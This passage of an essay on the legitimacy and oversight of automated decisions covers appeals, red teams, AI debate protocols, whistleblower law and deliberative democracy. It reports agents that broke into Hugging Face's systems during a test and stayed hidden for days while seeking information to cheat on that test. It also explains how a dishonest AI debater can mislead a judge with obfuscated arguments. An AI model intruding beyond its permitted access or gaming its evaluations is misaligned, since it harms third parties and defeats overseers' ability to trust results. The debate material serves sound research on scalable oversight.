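The most familiar form of adversarial review is an individual's right to appeal. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that constitutional due process requires a hearing before a state ends someone's welfare payments. The state has to give its reasons in advance, let the recipient confront hostile witnesses and provide an impartial decision-maker. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error, the likely value of further safeguards and the government's interest, including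 cost. Applying that test, it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing.

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation undermines these protections. Recipients can't tell what to dispute when a notice gives only the computer's conclusion, and hearing officers tend to trust the computer. Programmers can also change the law by accident when they translate it into code. For example, they built more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. Citron proposed that systems record the facts and rules behind each decision, so that agencies can give proper notice. She also wanted hearing officers to learn that people tend to over-trust computers, and to explain in detail whenever they rely on one.

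Better notice increases a claimant's chance of proving that a decision was wrong, but placing the burden of proof on the operator can protect her even if she can prove nothing. In the example above, the judge who rules against a silent operator errs in 5% of cases, whatever the claimant's chance of proof. If the claimant bears the burden, the judge errs in 35% of cases when her chance is 30%, and in 45% when it is 10%. Rights of appeal that leave the burden on the claimant therefore depend heavily on her access to records and legal help.

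In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the operator must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, as it often does for benefits or taxes, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them.

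The word "solely" in Article 22 could let an operator escape the rule by having an employee sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. An official who nearly always follows the software's output would have trouble arguing that the output was not itself a decision.

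The EU's Digital Services Act sets out a more detailed procedure for decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. Online platforms, except the smallest companies, must give reasons and let users complain free of charge for at least six months. They may not use software alone to decide these complaints. A user can also take the dispute to a certified body outside the company. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. A user who loses doesn't have to pay the platform's costs unless she clearly acted in bad faith. The body's decision isn't binding, but the rules on costs make it cheap for users to bring even small disputes.

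All these rights depend on someone noticing a decision and having the energy to fight it. A successful appeal usually corrects only one case, so some critics want groups to be able to contest the policy itself.

### Teams that attack a system before release

An operator can also pay a red team to try to make its system fail before anyone relies on it. The team can find rare failures that a random sample of cases would almost certainly miss. Its members might pose as fraudsters, submit contradictory documents or look for a harmless detail that changes the system's decision.

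Adversarial reviewers produce evidence that is usually hard to fake. Anyone with access can repeat the input and see whether the system fails again, so a regulator doesn't need to trust the reviewers' motives. Reviewers can also earn a fee for each fault they demonstrate, a direct payment for evidence that Tirole's model leaves out. The fee encourages hard work, but also trivial reports. The operator will naturally call most faults minor, so someone independent of both sides has to judge which ones should delay the release.

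A review that finds no serious fault is more reassuring if the team was likely to catch one. Suppose that half of all systems have a serious fault. If the team would find such a fault 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance that one exists to about 9%. If the team has two days and little access, and would find a fault only 20% of the time, the chance is still 44% after a clean result. An operator that sets the team's time and access therefore controls much of what the team's report can show. The review is an institutional check only if someone the operator doesn't control sets the time and access, or at least learns the results.

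### Debate between AI systems

People may be unable to judge the work of an AI system that knows much more than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes addressing this problem by training AI systems to argue against each other. Two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and each system is trained to win. Unlike lawyers, who may have to defend a false position, the systems can choose their answers, and both can give the same one.

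The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep her story consistent with everything the judge might check, while her opponent only has to find one flaw in it. Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters who describe a photograph of a cat to a judge who can't see it. The honest debater says that a small green area is the cat's eye. The liar says the animal is a dog and the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would continue above or below that spot. The liar now needs another story, and eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which the honest debater can reveal to the judge.

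A debate can be short even when the full argument is very long. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are really 78,498. She must also say how many are below 500,000, which fixes her count for the upper half. Her count for at least one half must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, picks a half where it is. Alice divides that half again, and after about twenty divisions they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and check whether that number is prime.

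Irving and colleagues express the same idea in terms of complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replace the human with a judge who works in polynomial time, meaning that her work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, she can solve the problems in the class P. If one system offers her a solution she can check, she can solve those in NP. With two perfect debaters and a polynomial number of turns, she can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since real debaters are not perfect and human judges are not algorithms.

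They also worry that people may favour arguments that support what they already believe, or lose track of a long debate. The debaters must be about equally strong, or the stronger one could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. In training, one system can play both sides to keep them equal, but a claimant facing a welfare agency has no equivalent way to match its strength. Equal debaters may still not be enough. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports tests in which an AI critic helped a weaker AI judge only if the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections.

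### Lies that nobody can locate

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half contains the error. Irving and colleagues could assume this because their theory gives the debaters unlimited computing power. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes what can go wrong without it. When people debated physics questions under a version of the protocol, dishonest debaters could often build what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, though neither knew where.

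They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it has smaller factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number *X*, and none above *X* other than itself. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but she can't say which without learning something about the factors. If the liar keeps dividing the range, almost every piece the judge checks will contain no factor, just as the liar said.

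The judge in a debate may be unable to tell a sound argument from a flawed one. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. One debater says that all the steps are right, and the other says that there is an error somewhere but can't point to it. If there is exactly one error and the judge checks 20 steps at random, she has a 2% chance of finding it, so she will usually see 20 correct steps whether the argument is sound or not. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be trustworthy only for arguments that are small enough to check or that would survive many errors. They think many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

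*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces protocols in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with far more computing power. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge, which gives up the main advantage of a short debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the debate short by changing Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now only gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question that a person can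 answer. Alice scores when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she scores more when the error is larger.

Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob can say each part is 90% likely to be true and the whole claim is certainly false, since one false part makes the whole claim false. Alice will probably pick a true part, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the error among ten parts again, his next estimate is off by about one point. To score well, she would have to know where Bob is badly wrong, and in an obfuscated argument she doesn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to a low score, on average, without using vastly more computation than she does.

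To protect the judge from obfuscated arguments, the protocol also rejects some correct ones. An honest Alice is sure to win only if she can answer every smaller question that arises and her argument is stable, meaning small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Formally, if each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, for some fixed ρ. Suppose that 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. At least ten of the 40 would have to be mistaken for the majority to disappear, so ρ is 40/10, or 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being mistaken, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%. If an argument has 1,000 steps and all are essential, ρ is 1,000, and the conclusion could be certain to be false even if each step had only a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

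Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback because the protocol can't tell a correct but fragile argument from an obfuscated one. They think people should distrust arguments that depend on many precise judgements anyway. The protocol also guarantees an honest Alice very little. If ρ is 4 and the debate has five levels of division, her guaranteed average score is only 1/4,096, while the last round alone can be worth up to one point. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original main theorem caused by its definition of stability. The corrected theorem answers half of the objection, because it shows that obfuscation need not let a liar win. An honest debater may still lose if she can find no stable argument for the truth.

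## The case for many independent sources of information

An audit or a hearing relies on the judgment of a single auditor or judge. If the auditor misses a fault, or the judge never receives the file that proves it, the public may have no other way to learn of it. Supporters of many independent sources therefore prefer several imperfect sources to one very good examiner, because an operator will find it harder to block them all.

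The idea comes from democratic theory. In *What Political Institutions Does Large-Scale Democracy Require?* (Dahl, 2015), the American political scientist Robert Dahl lists six institutions that a democratic country needs, including free elections, freedom of expression and alternative sources of information. Dahl says that citizens must have the right to read what they like, and that there must also be legally protected sources that neither the government nor any other single group controls. Without such sources, citizens can't understand the issues, take an effective part in politics or influence which questions the government takes up.

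When an agency is the only source of information about its automated decisions, it can control which problems legislators discuss. If it reports every flag from its fraud model as a fraud caught, legislators will argue about how to spend the savings. Nobody has to block an inquiry into wrongly suspended payments, because nobody outside the agency knows there is anything to investigate.

Dahl was writing about countries, and thought that a club or committee could do without some of these institutions because its members can meet and decide directly. Applying the requirement to an agency or a company therefore extends his argument, but the size of modern operators is a good reason to do so. The fraud model's 100,000 claimants can't meet, and none of them can see how the software treated the others. They also have no other benefits agency to go to, whereas customers can sometimes leave a company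 they distrust.

### Three conditions for challenging a policy

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, ask what the public would need to challenge an AI company's decisions about its systems. They name three conditions: the capability to organise, a separation of powers, and access to alternative and independent information.

People need to organise because few have the time or money to fight alone. Most existing rights of appeal belong to individuals, and courts often require proof that each member suffered a specific injury before they will hear a group. Public-interest groups influence technology companies mostly through personal contacts or public scandal. Cohen and Suzor want these groups to have formal routes into rule-making and oversight that don't depend on an invitation.

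Separation of powers means that the body running a system doesn't also set its limits and judge its performance. A company can create some of this separation internally if its safety staff have a professional duty to report problems and managers can't fire them for doing so. Customers can help too, as when a government buying software writes conditions into the contract and enforces them.

Cohen and Suzor think disclosure is not enough when the operator chooses what to publish and in what form. They cite evidence that the make-up of platforms' public archives of political advertisements influenced what journalists covered during elections. They accept that outsiders will always depend partly on operators' records. Central banks, for example, use banks' own models to test whether those banks could survive a crisis.

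Each condition is of little use without the others. A charity that has read sixty suspension letters may suspect that the fraud model is at fault. To have any effect, it needs the right to complain on behalf of all sixty people, a body that will hear the complaint and has some power over the agency, and figures showing that the sixty cases are not unusual.

### Guardians in a circle

If a regulator checks the auditors, someone has to check the regulator. In *Accountability and Responsibility Through Restorative Justice*, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite (2006) describes this as an infinite regress, because every hierarchy of guardians needs another guardian at the top, and if the top one is corrupt, nobody can stop it. He proposes arranging the guardians in a circle so that each can check all the others. A chain of five guardians has four checks, none of them on the guardian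 at the top. In a circle of five, the other four check each guardian, for a total of twenty checks. For instance, courts, the press and human rights groups can all check a prosecutor who abuses power.

These guardians don't have to be fully independent. Cohen and Suzor quote Braithwaite's earlier phrase for the ideal, "many semi-autonomous powers recursively checking one another." A semi-autonomous guardian has enough freedom to do its job and challenge the others, but can still be challenged itself. In one of Braithwaite's examples, a production manager at a drug company can overrule the quality-control manager's adverse findings only if the chief executive signs off. The findings can still be ignored, but a named person has to take responsibility for that decision.

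OpenAI's nonprofit board was closer to a single guardian with authority over the rest. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without giving staff or investors clear reasons, and he returned within days under pressure from both groups. Cohen and Suzor argue that a body that can dominate the others has little formal incentive to explain itself. A guardian that has to persuade others must give reasons and evidence, which the public can then examine.

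Too many guardians could also stop anything from getting done. In *A republican dispersion of powers* (2020), the philosopher Philip Pettit offers one way to avoid this. He compares a parliamentary government to an author, and the courts, independent agencies, media and citizens to editors who can demand changes. He prefers this arrangement to the American one, in which many legislators compete to write the law and can edit one another's proposals beyond recognition. For the fraud model, the parliamentary arrangement would leave the agency in charge of its system while several outsiders could find faults and press for corrections.

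### Complaints, whistleblowers and incident reports

Anyone who receives a decision can complain about it, and an ombudsman, a public official who investigates complaints against agencies, can usually demand the files. Complaints reveal harms that people notice. If 2% of the 4,950 honest claimants who lost their payments complain, there will be 99 complaints. If these are spread over fifty local offices, each office will receive about two, which will look like ordinary mistakes, but an ombudsman who receives all 99 will have a pattern to investigate.

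An agency can cut off this source of information without rejecting any complaints. Its letters can omit that software selected the claim, or it can quickly restore payments to everyone who complains so that no case reaches the ombudsman. Complaints also rarely expose a problem on their own. Cohen and Suzor list complaints, a whistleblower, the press and class actions among the routes that exposed Robodebt, an unlawful Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts.

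Employees can reveal what an operator knows but hasn't told anyone, such as a test result that managers decided to ignore, but operators can silence them by threatening their jobs. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recounts how Google dismissed researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, a technology that later became central to its products. Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

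California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it forbids developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against "covered employees" who report catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that companies must provide an anonymous way to report dangers. Once an employee has shown a violation, the company, which holds the records, must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions.

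The Act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't protect a contractor, or an engineer on another team who comes across evidence of such a risk, and a company affects how many people qualify when it assigns duties. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Because the Act concerns catastrophic risks, it also wouldn't protect someone who knew that a benefits model accused thousands of innocent people.

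New York's attorney general has opened a confidential portal where workers can report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies without going through their employer, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. From January 1, 2027, the state's RAISE Act will also let the attorney general sue large developers that fail to disclose their safety measures or report incidents promptly.

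Incident reports come from the operator, so they can contain details that nobody else has, but the operator has a motive to report as little as the law allows. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But under the Act, a loss of control over a model is critical only if it results in death or bodily injury, and few computer break-ins cause either.

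The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents showed how much depends on SB 53's reporting threshold. During a cybersecurity test, the agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and went undetected for days, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026). California said the incident did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

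Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it, so the public did not have to rely on SB 53, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A full account needed both companies, because Hugging Face could establish that someone had broken in, while OpenAI could explain that its models had done so to look for secret information that would let them cheat on the test. But the public found out this way only because the victim was a technology company able to notice a sophisticated attack and willing to talk about it.

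In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The state's attorney general sued the company on November 16 over the hack and at least 80 other alleged incidents involving its agents, according to Grande's *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, supports the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy and says California must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

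Cohen and Suzor would let the public file incident reports as well, which regulators could compare with the companies' own. Existing public records are patchy. The AI Incident Database, which Niu used to compare countries, draws on press coverage and other public sources, so a year without entries for a country shows only that no failure there became public enough to be recorded.

### Researchers, journalists and records requests

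Complaints and incident reports describe single events, so a researcher who wants to find out whether a platform's software promotes dangerous content to teenagers needs data on what it showed to millions of people. Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers studying risks to society as a whole request such data from platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. A national regulator vets the researchers. The platform has 15 days to object that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, and if it objects, it must propose another way to provide the data. The regulator decides, so the platform can delay access but can't simply refuse it.

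The detailed rules for these requests took effect only on October 29, 2025, three years after the Act passed. Article 40 also gives researchers access to data that is already public on a platform. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. Article 40 doesn't apply to a welfare agency's fraud model, and journalists generally don't qualify as vetted researchers.

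Journalists and citizens can run their own tests without asking permission. They can send a hiring website matched applications under different names, or collect the advertisements a platform shows to volunteers, as the Australian Ad Observatory does. Outsiders sometimes ask questions that official testers have missed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had tested facial recognition software for years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues credit an outside audit, *Gender Shades*, with changing this. NIST then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

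An operator can prevent outside testing by blocking the testers' accounts or forbidding automated data collection in its terms of service. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. Some systems are closed to outside tests from the start. For example, anyone who sent invented claims to a benefits agency to see which ones it flagged would risk prosecution for fraud.

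Freedom-of-information laws let almost anyone ask a public body for records such as the contract for a fraud model, the instructions to caseworkers or the number of claims flagged each month. Agencies can refuse by citing trade secrets or the need to keep fraudsters from learning how the model works. The information may also not exist. If an agency never reinvestigates flagged claims, it has no record of how many came from honest people.

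Freedom of information laws mostly don't apply to private companies, although in Europe people can ask a company for the data it holds about them, and a group can pool what its members receive. Cohen and Suzor suggest extending similar rules to AI companies. They would let the public challenge claims of trade secrecy and have someone check at random how companies handle requests.

### Several evaluators with equal access

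An evaluator that needs a company's permission to see confidential material has a reason to be lenient, since the company may deny it access after a harsh report. Branch complains that developers still largely decide what outside researchers can see. If every qualified evaluator had a right to the same access, a company could not use access to punish evaluators for their conclusions or to favour lenient ones.

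Giving evaluators equal access would also make their disagreements more informative. At Anthropic, for example, METR has much broader access than SecureBio. If two such evaluators disagreed about a risk, a reader couldn't tell whether one had better methods or had seen more. If they had the same access, the disagreement would have to come from their methods or judgement, which other experts could examine.

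Using more evaluators increases the security risk, because each one adds people who could leak a dangerous finding or a trade secret. Whoever decides which evaluators qualify can limit them to one or two, so the operator should not make that decision.

### Noise and free-riding

Critics object that many channels produce many false alarms, and that each watchdog may leave the work to the others. Game theorists call the second problem the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that several watchdogs hear of a possible fault and any one of them could prove it. For each watchdog, the burden of investigating is half as large as the benefit of having the fault exposed. A lone watchdog will investigate, but when there are several, each is willing to investigate only if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others will do nothing.

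If two watchdogs behave alike, each investigates half the time, and there is a 25% chance that neither does. With five, each investigates about 16% of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to 42%. In general, if the cost is a share *r* of the gain and there are *n* watchdogs, the chance that nobody investigates is *r*ⁿᐟ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾. Adding more watchdogs of the same kind raises this chance toward *r*.

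Supporters of plural sources can reply that the calculation assumes any watchdog could do the work of any other. That is true of ten newspapers reading the same press release, but not of an ombudsman with complaint files and an employee with a suppressed test result, because each has evidence the other lacks and can't rely on the other to find it. The fraud model could have several faults that would be discovered in different ways.

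| Fault | Channel likely to reveal it | Channel likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest people lose their payments | Complaints to an ombudsman | The agency's reports, if it counts every flag as a fraud |
| The model misses frauds in some districts | Evaluators who reinvestigate a random sample of all claims | Complaints, since nobody complains about escaping detection |
| Managers ignored a test showing high error rates | A whistleblower | Journalists' own tests, since outsiders can't submit claims |
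| An update sends letters to 990 more honest people | Monthly figures from a freedom-of-information request, read alongside complaints | One claimant's appeal |

Different kinds of evidence also help separate real problems from noise. A rise in flags alone could come from more fraud, and a rise in complaints alone could come from fraudsters protesting. But if both rise in the month of an update, and the ombudsman finds that most of the new complainants are honest, the update is the most likely explanation. Someone still has to combine the evidence, and an ombudsman who must by law answer every complaint can't leave that to others as easily as a newspaper can.

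Some evidence from criminal justice suggests that different guardians catch different errors. Braithwaite cites a study by Declan Roche of 25 restorative justice programmes in six countries. In these programmes, offenders, victims and their families meet to agree on how to repair the harm. Participants more often stepped in to prevent outcomes that were too harsh, while courts and prosecutors, reviewing from above, more often corrected outcomes that were too lenient.

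## The case for public deliberation

Audits, hearings and independent sources can establish how many honest people an agency accuses of fraud, but someone still has to decide how many false accusations are acceptable. Suppose the agency could run its fraud model at a stricter setting, which flags only 60% of fraudulent claims but only 1% of honest ones.

| Setting | Frauds flagged | Honest people flagged | Claims classified correctly |
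|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 900 | 4,950 | 95.0% |
| Stricter | 600 | 990 | 98.6% |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |

The current setting catches 300 more frauds than the stricter one and stops the payments of 3,960 more honest people. An agency that prefers the current setting accepts about 13 wrongful suspensions for each extra fraud it catches. We can't use accuracy to judge whether that trade-off is right, because the most accurate policy in the table is to flag nobody. An auditor can confirm every number in the table, but her expertise doesn't give her the right to choose the policy.

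Deliberative democrats hold that such a choice is legitimate only if the people bound by it could accept the reasons for it. An agency might have a well-tested model and honest auditors and still not meet this standard. If it chose the current setting because a minister had promised to catch 900 fraudsters, it cannot give the 4,950 honest people who lost their payments as a result a reason they could accept.

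### Reasons that people could accept

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas stated this view most fully in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). He argued that threats and rewards can make people obey a rule, but only reasons can show them that it deserves obedience. In his view, a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. Anyone may join such a discussion, question any claim and raise any need without fear of the consequences. Laws are legitimate when they come from a legislative process that approximates these conditions and responds to open debate outside parliament.

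Agreement means little when people are afraid to disagree. Niu retells the story of Zhao Gao, a chancellor of China's Qin dynasty, who brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept quiet, and others said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had called it a deer, and the rest were terrified of him. A caseworker whose manager treats every disagreement with the software as a delay faces a milder form of the same pressure to agree.

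*Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (Cohen, 1989) describes an ideal procedure that real institutions should imitate. The participants are free, and they decide according to the reasons given for and against each proposal. They are equal, so wealth and power don't affect anyone's chance of being heard. They look for a consensus and vote if they can't find one. A decision is legitimate if equals could reach a free and reasoned agreement on it. Joshua Cohen adds, in a passage that Peter quotes in *Deliberative democracy*, that citizens regard their basic institutions as legitimate to the extent that these make free public deliberation possible.

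Having to address people as equals rules out some reasons. For example, the agency can tell claimants that fraud drains money meant for them, but not that it tolerates their losses because they seldom vote.

A decision that benefits everyone may still fall short of self-rule. Lafont's *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?* describes this ideal as requiring that people make their own laws and decide for themselves what is good for them. An agency that correctly guessed what claimants would have chosen would still have made the choice without them.

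### Fair procedures that tend to be right

The American philosopher David Estlund argues that fairness alone gives a decision little authority. A coin toss treats everyone equally, but few people would feel bound by a policy chosen that way. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he argues that democracy is valuable partly because it applies intelligence to political problems. Trejo-Mathys explains in *Authority, Legitimacy and Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Law* that Estlund accepts that some people know more than others about what is politically right, but denies that this gives them authority to make the law. His reason is that other citizens could reasonably doubt the judgement or motives of any group that claimed such knowledge.

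In Estlund's own view, epistemic proceduralism, a decision is legitimate if it comes from the most accurate procedure that all reasonable people could accept, provided that procedure does better than chance. Suppose a coin toss picks the better policy 50% of the time, a public procedure 70% and a committee of experts 85%, but some citizens have reasonable grounds to reject the committee. Estlund would choose the public procedure. Its decisions bind people even in the 30% of cases when it is wrong, much as a jury's verdict binds after a fair trial.

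An agency therefore can't defend a useless model on the grounds that it consulted the public. A vendor also can't claim a right to set policy just because its model outperforms officials. But a legislature could use audited figures like those in the table above to choose a setting itself, which would make its procedure better informed without handing the decision to experts.

Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, rejects Estlund's appeal to a standard of correctness outside the procedure. Peter holds that a decision is legitimate if the process was fair both politically and in how it handled knowledge. This view fits the choice of a system's setting better than individual cases. Discussion cannot change whether a particular claimant committed fraud, but there may be no independently correct number of wrongful suspensions to accept.

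### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists often classify legitimacy by the stage of government that produces it. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and the government's response to it, from output legitimacy, which comes from policies that work. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the process in between. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt) describes input as government by the people, output as government for the people, and throughput as government with the people. In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt and Wood (2019) judge throughput by its accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness.

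Audits, adversarial review and plural sources mostly improve throughput, the quality of the decision process. An audit that counts wrongful suspensions also measures output, the quality of the results, and a successful appeal corrects one of those results. Plural sources also help with input, citizens' influence on decisions, because voters can't respond to a harm they have never heard of. But a country could have all three checks without giving its citizens any say over which setting the agency uses.

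Schmidt and Wood report a common view that good results can partly make up for low participation, and high participation for poor results, but that good procedure cannot replace either. Bad procedure can still discredit both. A welfare agency with excellent audits and appeals would still need a mandate from the legislature and tolerable results. Schmidt and Wood also warn against treating their criteria as a checklist, because the criteria can conflict. For example, an agency that opened its consultations to everyone might hear from many more software vendors than charities.

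Private companies have more trouble with input, since most people affected by their systems never voted for anyone who authorised them. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts and publishes reasoned opinions. Such a body can improve how Meta moderates speech, but it can't justify Meta having so much power over speech. Abiri wants recognised public institutions to take part in making the rules, operators to explain them in forms familiar to local people, and anyone affected to have access to impartial review.

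Abiri is writing about perceived legitimacy, so the argument gives operators a reason to expect people to resist even very accurate systems, but it doesn't show that they are right to.

### Danaher's argument about algocracy

The best-known argument that automated decisions threaten normative legitimacy is in *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016). Danaher defines an algocracy as a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. He sets aside worries about privacy and asks what happens when people can't follow the reasons for a decision. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

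1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must let people participate in them and understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits participation and understanding.
3. Therefore, reliance on such systems threatens the legitimacy of decision-making.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each product to whatever shelf has room. Workers know that this saves space and time, but they can't find anything without the software. He thinks citizens need more than this kind of general understanding when the state uses force. They should be able to examine the factors that a tax-evasion model relies on, not just know that it finds likely evaders. Trade secrets, rules that no human wrote and layers of interacting software make this difficult.

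He doesn't conclude that governments should scrap these systems. The systems can find tax evasion that understaffed tax offices miss, and a carefully built one might discriminate less than a biased official. He looks for ways to keep people involved, such as improving their reasoning with drugs or implants, or giving them personal AI assistants that explain the government's software. He doubts that any of these would be enough alone. People with enhanced reasoning might still be unable to follow a system with billions of parts, and people who rely on an assistant may defer to it.

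Danaher's objection to human review matters for auditors. Some models are too complex for anyone to review. Where experts can understand a model, citizens and judges have to take the experts' word for it. People who know more then rule in place of the algorithm, an arrangement that Danaher, following Estlund, calls epistocracy.

This objection is strong against an auditor who decides what is acceptable as well as what is true. But an auditor who reports that 4,950 of 5,850 suspended claimants were honest gives the public a fact that anyone can use without understanding the model. If she only certified the model as "acceptable", she would be making a choice that belongs to the public. Audits weaken Danaher's second premise when they give citizens facts they can argue about, even if the system itself is incomprehensible. Citizens still have to trust her figures, but a rival auditor or a claimant's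 lawyer can test them. Danaher accepts that modern governments already depend on experts, but he regards this as a compromise that they should try to overcome.

His first premise doesn't specify who has to understand the procedure. If every claimant must be able to follow every calculation, much ordinary tax law is illegitimate too. If it is enough for somebody to understand, a secret committee of statisticians would satisfy the premise.

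### Who should receive the reasons

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) proposes a standard between these extremes, called the publicity requirement. Any reasonably competent member of the political community must be able to determine whether those who govern are doing so legitimately and with proper authority. The requirement applies to governments and to companies that use software to govern, for instance by deciding what people may say online.

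Lazar separates three questions about any use of power: whether its aims are justified, whether it follows proper rules, and whether the people using it have the right to do so. Good results are relevant only to the first. To show why publicity matters for the other two, he imagines a town that wants 100 special constables to enforce its litter laws. A computer picks them at random, tells only them and keeps no record. A passer-by ordered to pick up some litter then has no way to tell a constable from an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

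Under the publicity requirement, people need to know what rule the system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats similar cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse its decisions, and who is responsible. They also need a record that traces the operator's authority back to the public. They don't need a technical account of the model. For many purposes an explanation of the whole system is enough, and an operator doesn't have to explain every decision in advance as long as it can do so when asked. If publishing details would help people cheat, the operator can explain them privately to elected representatives.

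An auditor can therefore examine the model on the public's behalf, but she can't do all of the judging. For the fraud model, citizens should learn which setting the agency uses, how many honest people it affects, who chose it and under what law. A certificate that said only that the agency had passed wouldn't let anyone judge the rule or the agency's right to apply it.

Some philosophers object that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. Patients would rather have a treatment that works for unknown reasons than a worse one that their doctor can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has three features that often make opacity tolerable: trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same outcome. The fraud model is further from meeting these conditions than Utah's acne app, because the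 agency's interest in saving money conflicts with the claimants' interest in being paid.

A different reply is that opacity is bad only because it stops people from exercising other rights, such as the right to appeal. On this view, an opaque system with generous appeals might be legitimate. The argument is persuasive for a claimant who only wants her money back, but less so for the rest of the public, who need to know whether the agency is following the law even if everyone who appeals gets a fair hearing.

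Lazar's focus on the community also leaves out people who need reasons about their own case. In *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2026) describes a 27-year-old West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities. Her funding from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, fell from $130,000 to $72,000 when a vendor began using a proprietary algorithm, and she could no longer stay in her family home. A federal court ruled in her favour because the vendor had not disclosed the factors in the algorithm or given a reason for her individual result.

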